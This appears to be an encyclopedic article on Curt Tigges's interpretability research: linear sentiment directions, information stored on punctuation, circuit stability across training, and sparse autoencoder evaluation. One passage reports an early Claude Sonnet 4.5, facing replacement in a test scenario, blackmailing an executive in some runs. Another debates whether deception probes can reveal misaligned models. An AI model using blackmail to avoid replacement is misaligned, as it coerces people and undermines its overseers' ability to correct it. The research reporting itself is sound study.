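# Curt Tigges: linear representations and the evaluation of sparse autoencoders

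## Who Curt Tigges is and what his research asks

Curt Tigges is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how to reverse engineer neural networks. In his best-known paper, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that language models represent how positive or negative a text is along a single direction in their internal activations, and that they store part of this information on punctuation. He has since co-authored papers on how the mechanisms for simple tasks develop during training, on whether a popular tool called the sparse autoencoder finds basic units, and on how to benchmark that tool. In much of this work, he tries to determine which parts of a model's internal state correspond to something a person could name, and how to tell whether the model uses them.

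In April 2023 he published a walkthrough on the blog of EleutherAI, an open research group that trains and studies language models. It covered models trained with RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which a second model, trained on human preferences, scores the first model's outputs, and the first model is trained to score higher. Few people had studied the internals of such models at the time, partly for lack of tools, and Tigges mostly wanted to show that this work was approachable.

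That year he also took part in SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research now called MATS. His mentor was Neel Nanda, who had created TransformerLens, the software library Tigges used in the walkthrough. The programme funded two months in Berkeley and led to the sentiment paper, which came out in October 2023 and lists Tigges's affiliation as EleutherAI. According to the paper's author statement, Nanda suggested the project, Oskar Hollinsworth did the work on the sentiment direction, and Tigges concentrated on circuits and discovered that sentiment is stored on punctuation.

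He later joined Decode Research. It builds and operates Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring what goes on inside models, according to the site's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025). Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of one small model, and Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, credits Joseph Bloom with turning it into a research platform in 2024. In a grant request on Manifund, a site where funders publicly discuss and fund projects, Decode listed its team as Bloom, Tigges and Johnny Lin. The team asked for funding for the computing needed to produce 40 million "feature dashboards", pages that each describe one learned feature, and had made about a fifth of them at the time.

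As of December 2026, the evidence is weaker for Tigges's title at Decode, science lead, and for his later move to Goodfire, a company that uses interpretability to understand and design AI systems. Both details come from a third-party copy of his professional profile. Goodfire's research page does not list his name up to June 2026, but it gives only lead authors, so his absence does not show whether he moved there.

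His position in the author lists varies, which matters when attributing conclusions to him. ML Anthology, a bibliographic database, lists him first on the sentiment and circuits papers, fifth of eight on the paper about basic units, and fourth of fifteen on the benchmark, SAEBench.

### Directions, patching and circuits

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Each layer takes that vector as input and adds its output to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and the vector at a given layer and token is called an activation. The components that add to the stream are attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and MLPs, small networks that process each position separately.

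According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent properties of their input as directions in the space of possible activations. A toy case makes this concrete. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, and the sentiment direction was d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. To project an activation onto d, multiply the matching entries and add up the results. If "wonderful" has the activation (2, 1, 3), its score is

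0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2.0.

"Dreadful", at (−1, −2, 3), scores −2.2. "Table", at (0.8, −0.6, 3), scores exactly 0, although neither of its first two entries is zero. No single entry determines sentiment here, because the score depends on a combination of entries. The third entry is the same for all three words and could represent something unrelated, such as the text being in English. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the score is calculated the same way.

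The model may not use a score that tracks sentiment, so researchers test this by intervening on its activations. In ablation, they remove a component or a direction. Removing the sentiment from "wonderful" means subtracting 2.0 × d, which leaves (0.8, −0.6, 3), the vector for "table". Researchers often set the score to its average over a dataset instead of to zero, because zero may rarely occur in the model's normal activations. In activation patching, they replace some of the activations with those from another input. Giving "wonderful" the score of "dreadful" changes its vector to (−0.52, −2.36, 3) and leaves everything outside the sentiment direction unchanged. If the model then finishes a glowing review with "terrible", the direction has a causal role.

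In his RLHF walkthrough, Tigges started with a version of GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer model from 2019, that wrote movie reviews. He trained a copy to write only negative ones, using an automatic sentiment classifier in place of human judges, and then gave both models the prompt "This movie was really". A language model gives every candidate for the next token a score, called a logit, and the difference between two candidates' logits determines their relative probability. The logit for "bad" minus the logit for "good" was −0.09 in the original model, nearly a tie, and 2.02 in the retrained copy, which makes "bad" about seven and a half times as probable as "good". Tigges then copied activations from the retrained model into the original, piece by piece, a variant of patching that copies between models instead of between inputs. Copying the output of two attention heads in the second-to-last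 layer was enough to change the original's answer from "good" to "bad".

The result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the original model was so close to a tie that a small change would tip it, and the training had altered only the last two layers, which left few places to look. Tigges called the analysis preliminary because he had examined only one prompt and had not recovered the retrained model's full behaviour. His later work follows the same procedure of choosing a narrow behaviour, measuring it with a logit difference and patching to find the parts responsible. Those parts make up a circuit, a subset of a model's components that carries out most of a given task.

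### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers have to think of sentiment before they can look for a sentiment direction. Tigges and colleagues contrasted this approach with dictionary learning, in which an algorithm lists many features that researchers then try to interpret. A toy dataset is enough when starting from a known concept, but this approach misses whatever nobody thought to look for.

The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the main dictionary-learning tool in Tigges's later papers. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. In its basic form an encoder turns the activation x into a list of strengths z, one for each dictionary entry:

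z = ReLU(W x + b)

W and b are learned numbers, and ReLU sets every negative value to zero. An entry of the dictionary is a latent. Each latent i has a strength zᵢ, usually zero, and a direction dᵢ of length 1. The decoder adds up the directions, weighted by their strengths, plus a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training then minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + …)

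The first part is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, and the number λ sets how heavily. With c at zero and three latents whose directions are (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.8, −0.6, 0), strengths of 2, 3 and 1 exactly rebuild the vector for "wonderful", (2, 1, 3). At λ = 0.5, the total loss is 3.0 with all three latents active and 3.5 with the third switched off, so keeping it on is better. At λ = 2, the losses are 12 and 11, so switching it off is better. A heavier penalty therefore gives a shorter but less accurate description, and no setting of λ is correct in itself.

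Real dictionaries usually have many more latents than the activation has entries. The reason is superposition, the idea that a model fits more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This can work if few features are present at once, which is also why the SAE is trained to produce sparse descriptions.

The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary, which affects which latents the SAE learns. In a larger dictionary, several specific latents may replace one general latent, which is called feature splitting. For example, a small SAE might have a single latent for unfavourable reviews, while a larger one has separate latents for boredom, bad acting and poor value. It is then unclear which dictionary lists the model's own units, or whether the model has such units at all.

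Tigges and colleagues had the same doubt about the sentiment direction. They asked whether it was universal or "merely the first principal component" of several directions used in different sentiment tasks, and suspected that it would split into more specific features. Three years later, *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the related question of whether the way a text uses sentiment changes how a model represents that sentiment, beyond the direction that all cases share.

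### What he has said the work is for

In the 2023 walkthrough, written under his name alone, Tigges gave a safety reason for studying models trained by reinforcement learning. He said such training produces behaviour that people need to understand "as we delegate more tasks" to the models, and he named planning, deception and the internal representation of goals as things to examine. In the sentiment paper, Tigges and his three co-authors also hoped their line of research would eventually help detect deception, though they thought it "a bit naive" to expect a single deception direction.

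Two years later he defended this kind of work against an objection that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an AI safety lab, had raised in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*. Greenblatt considered what evidence would persuade people to take a costly step, such as withdrawing a model from use, because the model was misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers did not intend. Suppose a lab trains an add-on that honestly reports what a model expects to happen, and it warns that an action would have terrible consequences, and not by accident. If humans could not understand why, even with an explanation, Greenblatt doubted that the warning would trigger a strong response, however well supported the method was. He had the same doubt about a deception probe, a classifier that reads a model's activations, firing at suspicious moments.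 He thought the evidence would have to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

Greenblatt thought methods that look inside models could be useful in several ways. They could help researchers find an input on which the model does something plainly bad. A robust detector of misalignment would let developers test ways of removing it, and staff who already trusted the detector could change how they handle the model. Internal evidence could also form a minor or moderate part of the case for one interpretation of an incident over another.

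Tigges replied in an April 2025 comment on the forum LessWrong. He agreed that decision-makers would at first act only on behavioural findings, but was not sure he accepted the advice to researchers that followed from this. He expected behavioural evidence and evidence from inside models to converge. Researchers would keep finding worrying cognition inside models, especially in "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it), and others would mostly ignore it. Then an easily understood case of misbehaviour would draw scrutiny, and people would want to know its causes and warning signs. Tools developed in parallel would then become much more valuable, provided they were predictive.

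Greenblatt answered that it would be good if internal methods helped investigate misalignment that had already appeared, but he doubted that one such success would make later internal evidence much more convincing. He thought this would take many successes, on misalignment that arises in production models. Tigges's reply therefore depends mostly on its proviso about prediction, because a detector becomes trustworthy through a record of correct alarms and few false ones, and flawed models built in a laboratory supply only part of that record.

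A case from 2026 fits the last stage of his forecast. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, researchers studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model that had learned during its final training to comply with some harmful requests it used to refuse. They used probes to identify the training examples responsible, and the behaviour fell significantly after they removed those examples and retrained the model. Internal methods traced a visible fault to its cause, as Tigges expected. But anyone could see the fault in the model's answers, so the case is little evidence of whether people would believe a probe's result if all the evidence for it were internal.

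His forecast also depends on the legible misbehaviour appearing in time. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, says that researchers rarely examine the inference from good behaviour on a finite set of tests to underlying alignment. If that inference is weak, a misaligned model could pass its tests, and the scrutiny Tigges was counting on would not begin. Greenblatt saw a related limit, which is that a model's harmful actions leave no legible evidence once they are too subtle for people to understand even with help. Researchers would most need internal methods in such cases, but would also find it hardest to persuade anyone with them.

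Tigges has also written about AI welfare, in a July 2024 essay for the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that making it a priority means first doing basic research on consciousness: its physical correlates, how separate processes combine into one experience, and whether the material a mind runs on matters. He considered this more urgent than asking language models how they feel. He estimated that the world's AI chips in early 2023 performed as much computation as one to ten million human brains, and that they could surpass all human brains combined within seven to nine years if capacity tripled annually. He stressed that the estimate covered only computation, and that nobody knows how much experience, if any, accompanies it. His argument takes as an axiom that only conscious experience matters for welfare. Someone who thinks that preferences or goals can matter without experience has less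 reason to put consciousness research first.

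## Sentiment as a direction, and circuits over training, 2023 to 2024

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues expanded their 2023 sentiment preprint for BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks. The new version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), added more models and a test on longer film reviews. Tigges and Hollinsworth were equal first authors, with Hollinsworth working on the sentiment direction and Tigges on the circuits. Tigges discovered that a model gathers information about a phrase on a later token, such as a comma, and then reads it from there. The paper calls this the summarization motif.

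### Finding the direction

The search began with a toy dataset of film reviews built from one template. A typical review read "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", followed by a conclusion for the model to complete. The adjective and verb were both positive or both negative. The team recorded the model's activations at the adjective and looked for a direction that separated positive reviews from negative ones.

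They used three main methods. K-means sorts the activations into two clusters without labels, and the direction runs from the centre of one to the centre of the other. Logistic regression learns from labelled examples which weights best separate the two groups, and those weights give the direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) searches step by step for the direction along which patching changes the model's answers the most.

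Patching along a direction is the operation that gave "wonderful" the score of "dreadful" in the toy case above. If d is a direction of length 1, and a and b are activations from two opposite prompts, the patched activation is

a′ = a − (a · d) d + (b · d) d

The second term removes a's own score along d, and the third puts in b's.

In Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, the three methods gave similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.82 and 0.95. Their similarity to a random direction was at most 0.02. Tigges and colleagues concluded that all the methods were finding noisy versions of the same direction. This conclusion is less convincing for some other models they tested. The similarity between k-means and DAS was only 0.30 in StableLM-3B, and no pair of methods had a similarity above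 0.55 in Gemma-2B.

The score also depends on context. In "You never fail", the score of "fail" is negative after the first layers of GPT-2 small and positive after the later ones. The team tried 27 examples with negation, and the score changed sign in at least 96% of them with each of the three methods of finding the direction.

They then tested the direction on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of human-labeled sentences from real film reviews. They made 460 pairs of phrases from examples that Pythia-1.4b classified correctly, and swapped the scores within each pair at a single layer. The table shows the share of answers that flipped at each method's best layer.

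| Direction | Toy reviews | Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

A direction learned from a few dozen adjectives reversed more than half of the model's classifications of real reviews when it was found with DAS, which selects for this effect. No other method came close to that figure. The authors warned that DAS could overfit its dataset or push activations into states the model never normally produces, and they included the simpler methods as a check. Overfitting to the toy reviews would have made the Treebank result worse, so the abnormal activations are the more serious concern here. The simpler methods confirm that the direction has a causal role, but suggest a much smaller one.

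The 2024 version added 2,000 reviews from the film site IMDB, most of them several sentences long. Removing the DAS direction at every token and layer of Pythia-2.8b lowered the model's accuracy from 100% to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### One direction or a family of them

The authors doubted that the direction was universal, so they let DAS search for two or more directions at once. If sentiment needed several, the extra ones should have helped on new text, but they helped only on the toy data. On the Treebank, the share of flipped answers fell from 53.5% with one direction to 49.0% with two and 39.4% with three. This is decent evidence that one direction carries whatever transfers from the toy reviews to real ones, though it does not rule out further directions that the toy reviews never activate.

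They also asked whether positive and negative sentiment might have separate directions. Tigges and colleagues had found another direction that marks emotionally loaded words of either kind. If v is that direction and s is the sentiment direction, then v + s represents positive sentiment and v − s represents negative sentiment. One can also recover v and s from the positive and negative directions, so the two descriptions are equivalent and neither is more correct.

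A later paper, *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, compared texts that described the same events in different tones or for different audiences. A shared sentiment direction appeared in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, but after the researchers removed it, the remaining variation was still organised by tone and audience. They then steered a Llama model by adding a direction to its activations as it generated text. Steering along the tone components shifted the tone and kept the requested sentiment in 98.7% of prompts, so tone and sentiment seem largely separable.

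Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied a much larger model, the company's own Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations for that emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. The vectors varied most along an axis from negative to positive emotions, which accounted for 26% of the variance and correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. A second axis, which roughly tracked intensity, accounted for 15%.

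The sentiment direction thus has a counterpart in a far more capable model, but most of the variation between emotions lies outside it. That variation affects behaviour. In one test, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 played a company's email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned of an executive's affair. It used blackmail in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and steering towards "calm" lowered it to zero. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" also lowered it, so a measure of positive against negative sentiment would have predicted the risk poorly. Sofroniew and colleagues stressed that none of this implies that the model feels anything. They credited the sentiment paper with similar earlier observations, including the effect of negation.

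### Sentiment stored on punctuation

Tigges first saw signs of the summarization motif in GPT-2 small. When the model completed "This movie is" after a toy review, some attention heads at the last word read "incredible" and "enjoyed" directly. Two earlier heads also wrote the sentiment onto the second "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own, and later heads read it from there.

The circuit had nine heads. When the team patched it at the adjective and the verb, 97% of answers flipped, compared with 58.3% when they patched only along the sentiment direction. The direction therefore explains most but not all of what this circuit does. The team acknowledged that they had probably missed some circuitry, perhaps because other components compensate when one is disabled.

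A harder task made the motif clearer. Each prompt is a short story that begins, for example, "John hates parties," and adds that he avoids them, while Mary loves parties and joins them. Both are invited to a gala, and the story ends with "John feels very". The model has to choose between "excited" and "nervous". In Pythia-2.8b, the smallest model that could do this, the information takes roughly the following route:

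1. The comma after "John hates parties" collects the sentiment of the phrase.
2. Attention heads at the second "John" and at "feels" read mostly from that comma.
3. Later heads at the final word read from "John" and "feels", and shift the scores of the two possible answers.

Punctuation would suit this purpose because, as *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the full stop is the first position where information about the whole sentence is available. These models read from left to right, so a token's activation can contain information only about that token and earlier ones.

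Heads might read from a comma without the answer depending on it, so the team used patching to test whether it did. An attention head has a pattern, which sets how much it reads from each position, and value vectors, which hold what it reads there. The team kept the patterns fixed so that the heads could not shift to other positions, and replaced value vectors with those from a story in which the two characters' tastes were swapped. Replacing whole phrases, punctuation included, cut the logit difference by 75%. Replacing only the words cut it by 38%, and replacing only the commas cut it by 37%, so about half of the effect passed through the punctuation.

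Tigges and colleagues attributed the last figure to the two commas alone in the preprint, but in the 2024 version they described the same run as patching two commas and two full stops. The even split does not hold in every model. In Mistral-7b, punctuation alone cut the logit difference by 100% and the words alone by 16%, while in Gemma-2b the figures were 42% and 68%. Punctuation mattered in all seven models the team tried.

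The model relied more on punctuation as the distance grew. Another version of the story ended the preference with a full stop ("John loves parties.") and followed it with irrelevant text about hats and bicycles. The ratio below compares the effect of patching the full stops with the effect of patching the phrases before them.

| Irrelevant tokens after the phrase | Effect of full stops relative to phrases |
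|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

At 22 tokens, the full stops mattered 15% more than the phrases. The authors suggested that the motif may become more important as models handle longer texts, but 22 tokens is only a sentence or two. The ratio also doesn't show whether the full stops gained influence or the phrases lost it.

The paper's headline figure comes from the Treebank. The team selected reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. It fell to 62% when they removed the sentiment direction at every token, and to 82% when they removed it only at commas. Guessing gives 50%, so the model had 50 points of above-chance accuracy to lose:

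everywhere: (100 − 62) / 50 = 76%

commas only: (100 − 82) / 50 = 36%

Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. Replacing the entire activation at each comma with an average one left accuracy at 81%, almost the same as removing only the sentiment direction there. So for this task, nearly all the useful information at the commas lay along that direction. The results lack a comparison with an equal number of ordinary words, which would show how special commas are.

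Later studies of punctuation covered other kinds of information and had mixed results. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a model to reconstruct earlier text from the activations at a single token. This worked best from punctuation and words such as "the", and worst from nouns. When they deleted punctuation from the input, Mistral-7B's score on a long-text reasoning test fell from 37.3% to 32.2%. The reconstruction result shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The lower score is weak evidence that the model stores information at punctuation, because deleting punctuation also makes a text harder to read.

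Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*. They trained three models on logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" At each layer, they set the activations of the full stops and question marks to zero to see whether the model needed them, then set all the other activations to zero to see whether punctuation was enough. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of a DeepSeek model's 24 and none of Gemma's.

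The Gemma result does not contradict the sentiment paper, because the task was different and the standard much stricter. Punctuation can carry some of the information without being necessary or sufficient. But the Gemma result is evidence against treating punctuation as a general store of meaning in language models. How much information a model stores at punctuation seems to depend on the model and the task.

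Sofroniew and colleagues measured emotion vectors in Claude at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model answers. These readings correlated at 0.87 with the emotion in the answer, compared with 0.59 for readings at the punctuation that ended the user's message. They used only eight prompts. They also did not patch the colon in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the answer depends on the information found there.

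### Circuits over training

Tigges had traced each sentiment circuit in a single finished model. But developers often keep training their models, and the models people use are usually much larger than GPT-2. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues therefore asked whether findings about a circuit in one small, finished model also hold at other points in training and in models of other sizes.

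The Pythia models suited this question because each has 154 saved versions from different points in its training on 300 billion tokens. The team looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and also tracked performance in models with up to 12 billion. They used four simple tasks: picking the right name, matching a pronoun to a name, choosing a later year and making a verb agree with its subject. For each saved version, they estimated how much each connection mattered and looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

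They studied the name task most closely. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". One group of attention heads detects that "John" appears twice. A second group uses this to direct a third group away from "John", so the third group copies "Mary" to the output. Other heads lower the score of the repeated name.

The heads in these roles changed during training, but the algorithm stayed the same. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance held up. At each version tested, the team measured the share of the effect that passed through each step, and found no sharp shifts when heads changed roles. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer. The larger models used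 much the same algorithm, although their circuits tended to have more components.

The name-copying heads also appeared at similar points in training across model sizes, after 2 to 8 billion tokens. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks any faster. On the name task, the two largest models learned about as fast as the 160-million-parameter one.

A statement about what a particular head does may go out of date with further training, while a description of the steps is more likely to last. But Tigges and colleagues measured this stability on only one of their four tasks, and all four were easy enough for small models. They thought it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more ways to reach an answer, would show different trends. The Pythia models also share an architecture and training data, which could explain some of the similarity between sizes. The team studied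 only the initial training, although the fine-tuning that deployed models undergo was part of the reason for the question.

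## Whether sparse autoencoders find basic units, 2024 to 2026

Some researchers had conjectured that an SAE with a large enough dictionary would find a model's "true features". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, including Tigges, tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) and found evidence against it.

They used the term "canonical units" for a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic. Unique means that there is only one correct set, so SAEs that find it should agree. Complete means that no feature is missing, and atomic means that no feature can be divided into smaller ones. A dictionary may have one of these properties without the others. For example, a list of every coloured shape is complete but not atomic, because "blue square" divides into "blue" and "square".

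The work began in the MATS programme in 2024 as two forum posts. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask tested for missing features. Tigges was not an author of that post, but he joined them for the workshop version later that year, *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024). In the August post, *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, Bart, Michael and Patrick (Bussmann, Pearce and Leask, going by the 2025 paper) broke single latents into parts.

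### Adding latents from a larger dictionary

SAE stitching compares two SAEs trained on the same activations but with dictionaries of different sizes. A researcher inserts one latent from the larger SAE into the smaller one and checks whether the reconstruction error falls or rises.

The toy activation for "wonderful", (2, 1, 3), shows why adding a latent to a smaller SAE could either lower or raise the error. If the smaller SAE has only the sentiment latent, (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the latent (0, 0, 1), then with strengths of 2 and 3 it produces (1.2, 1.6, 3), and the squared error is 1. Adding the missing latent, (0.8, −0.6, 0), at a strength of 1 lowers the error to 0. Adding a second copy of the sentiment latent instead, also at a strength of 2, counts the sentiment twice and raises the error to 5.

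Leask and colleagues called a latent in the larger SAE novel if it adds information the smaller SAE lacks, and a reconstruction latent if it repeats information the smaller SAE already has. Trying every combination would have taken too much computing, so they classified latents by cosine similarity, counting a latent as novel if its direction had a similarity below 0.7 to every direction in the smaller dictionary.

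They used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They also used two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The forum post reports what happened when Bussmann and Leask added each latent of the 1,536-latent GPT-2 SAE to the 768-latent one, one at a time:

| Type of latent | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|
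| Novel (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (879) | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 novel latents lowered the error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the smaller SAE, which responds to words such as "suggest" and "note", had a similarity to it of only 0.35. When "make sure" appeared, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger one's.

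This is good evidence that the smaller SAE was incomplete. The sorting into novel and reconstruction latents is less reliable, because about a third of the reconstruction latents also lowered the error. Bussmann and Leask called the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary, and the team lowered it to 0.4 for the Gemma SAEs. A different threshold would change the number of novel latents, but many would remain.

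Reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE. The team linked latents across the two SAEs wherever their similarity exceeded the threshold, and swapped each linked group together. They could move gradually from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding the novel latents and then swapping these groups. The swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents. Most single swaps raised the error, although the paper reports that swapping improved reconstruction on average.

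In some of the linked groups, a latent in the larger SAE resembled several latents in the smaller one, which looked more like combining features than splitting them. The sparsity penalty favours such combinations. Suppose "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions b and s of length 1. An SAE can reconstruct b + s with two latents at a strength of 1 each, for a total activity of 2, or with a single "blue square" latent pointing along b + s at a strength of √2, about 1.41. The reconstruction is identical but the single latent has a lower penalty, so training can push a large dictionary to include combinations even when the model represents colour and shape separately.

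### Taking latents apart

To look for such combinations, the team trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first SAE's latents, using no text. Each direction is a vector of the same length as an activation, so an SAE can learn to rebuild these directions too. The team called the second network a meta-SAE and its dictionary entries meta-latents.

In the August post, the direction for references to Albert Einstein came out as follows, leaving aside the constant that every SAE adds:

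Einstein ≈ 0.31 science + 0.30 famous people + 0.25 space + 0.21 German + 0.20 electricity and energy + 0.19 words starting with E

The 2025 paper shortens this to "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts fit Einstein only loosely, since his main work was on relativity and quantum mechanics. They also leave a lot out. If the six directions were perpendicular, they would account for about 37% of the squared length of the Einstein direction. Bart and colleagues wrote that "Einstein is greater than the sum of his meta-latents", and that the remainder might be unique to him or divide further.

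The meta-SAE decomposed the 49,152 latents of a GPT-2 SAE into 2,304 meta-latents, using four per latent on average. It explained 55.47% of the variance in the latents' directions.

The number of parts could vary because the team used the BatchTopK activation function. An ordinary TopK SAE keeps the k strongest latents for each input, while BatchTopK keeps the n × k strongest latents across a batch of n inputs. Suppose k is 2 and the latents have strengths of 5, 4 and 3 on the first input and 2, 1 and 0.5 on the second. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first and 2 and 1 from the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4 and 3 from the first and only 2 from the second. After training, a fixed strength threshold replaces the comparison within a batch.

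The meta-SAE work was an early use of BatchTopK. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) presented the method as a general improvement on TopK in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. They thanked Tigges for discussions, but he was not an author. At the same average number of active latents, BatchTopK usually reconstructed activations from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B more accurately than TopK. It used a single latent for some inputs and more than 80 for others.

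To test whether the decompositions made sense, Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, describe the latents and meta-latents. They then gave it the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. Its answer was correct for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. This shows that the meta-latents are usually related to the latent they make up. But the four wrong options were random latents, so matching the general topic would often have been enough.

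The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the team replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar one from smaller SAEs and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. They took this as evidence that large SAEs build their latents from those of small ones. In one example from the forum post, a general latent for "talk" in a 24,576-latent SAE had a single meta-latent, for talking. In a 49,152-latent SAE, the general latent had split into several latents, most of which combined the talking meta-latent with something else, such as "verbs used as nouns" or "let's".

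### Whether the model uses the parts

A sparse decomposition describes the geometry of a dictionary, but it doesn't show that the model represents Einstein by adding up "German" and "scientist". The model could have a separate Einstein feature whose direction lies close to those of related concepts, and a meta-SAE would decompose that direction too. Finding out which is true requires intervening on the model.

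In the August post, Bart and colleagues tried one on GPT-2 small. Replacing the SAE's "Tokyo" latent with its "Paris" latent changed the model's preferred answers about Tokyo to France, French, Europe and the euro. They then edited the parts of the Tokyo latent, removing three meta-latents (for cities, names starting with T and Japan) and adding one for features of Romance-language words. After this edit, the model placed Tokyo in Japan and Asia but gave its language as French and its currency as the euro.

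This suggests that some meta-latents allow finer control than the latents themselves. But the team found the edit by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents, and the preference for Japan over France shrank from 5.8 to 1.0 in log-probability. Another edit moved Tokyo to France by adding a meta-latent for the letters "-us", which the team found unsatisfactory as an explanation. They also tested only a few cities and did not check how the edits affected the model's other abilities. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the model uses these meta-latents.

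Commenters on the post disagreed about whether a meta-SAE would find anything in an ideal dictionary. One thought that a smaller, lossy meta-SAE might work even on an ideal SAE if ignoring rare properties of the data added little error. Another replied that ideal units would have no structure relating them, so a meta-SAE would find nothing, but was not sure that such a dictionary was possible or desirable.

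Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, turned the idea of leaving nothing to find into a training method. The main SAE and the meta-SAE learn in turns, and the main SAE pays a penalty for each direction that the meta-SAE can rebuild. For a rebuilding error e, the penalty is

p = exp(−e² / σ²)

where σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. On GPT-2 large, a moderate penalty reduced how often latents fired together by 7.5% on the measure Levinson used. A test of how well descriptions of the latents predicted their activity improved from 0.230 to 0.248. In one case, a latent for the word "too" separated into one for "too hot" and another for "me too".

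The gain was small, and only 51.6% of matched latents scored higher than before. A heavier penalty made latents fire together more often and damaged the reconstruction. Levinson attributed this to the penalty forcing apart directions whose overlap reflected real structure in the data. This is evidence against treating every decomposable latent as a fault, and Levinson granted that a latent for Einstein may still be a good use of a dictionary entry.

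Leask and colleagues argued that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features. They did not conclude that SAEs are useless, but recommended that researchers try several sizes and choose the one that suits their task. In tests where a classifier could use only one latent, the relationship between dictionary size and accuracy differed between datasets, which supported their argument. They acknowledged that their methods identify neither the canonical units nor the right size for a task. They had studied only two models and no very large SAEs, and they were uncertain whether canonical units exist.

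### Later work on uniqueness, curves and atoms

The 2025 paper discussed uniqueness much less than the other two properties. When the team compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a close counterpart, which suggests that training produces nearly the same dictionary each time.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting values, and matched the latents one to one. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 on each. The SAEs shared 42% of 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% of about 131,000 on Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE still appeared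 in no other. Many of these were easy to interpret, so any one SAE misses features that another would find.

The difference from the 94% figure probably comes from the choice of SAE. Paulo and Belrose noted that earlier studies had used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs. In their tests, SAEs with the sparsity penalty agreed with each other more than TopK ones did. Longer training raised agreement, and larger dictionaries lowered it. They recommended treating an SAE as a useful way of dividing up activations, similar to the advice from Leask and colleagues.

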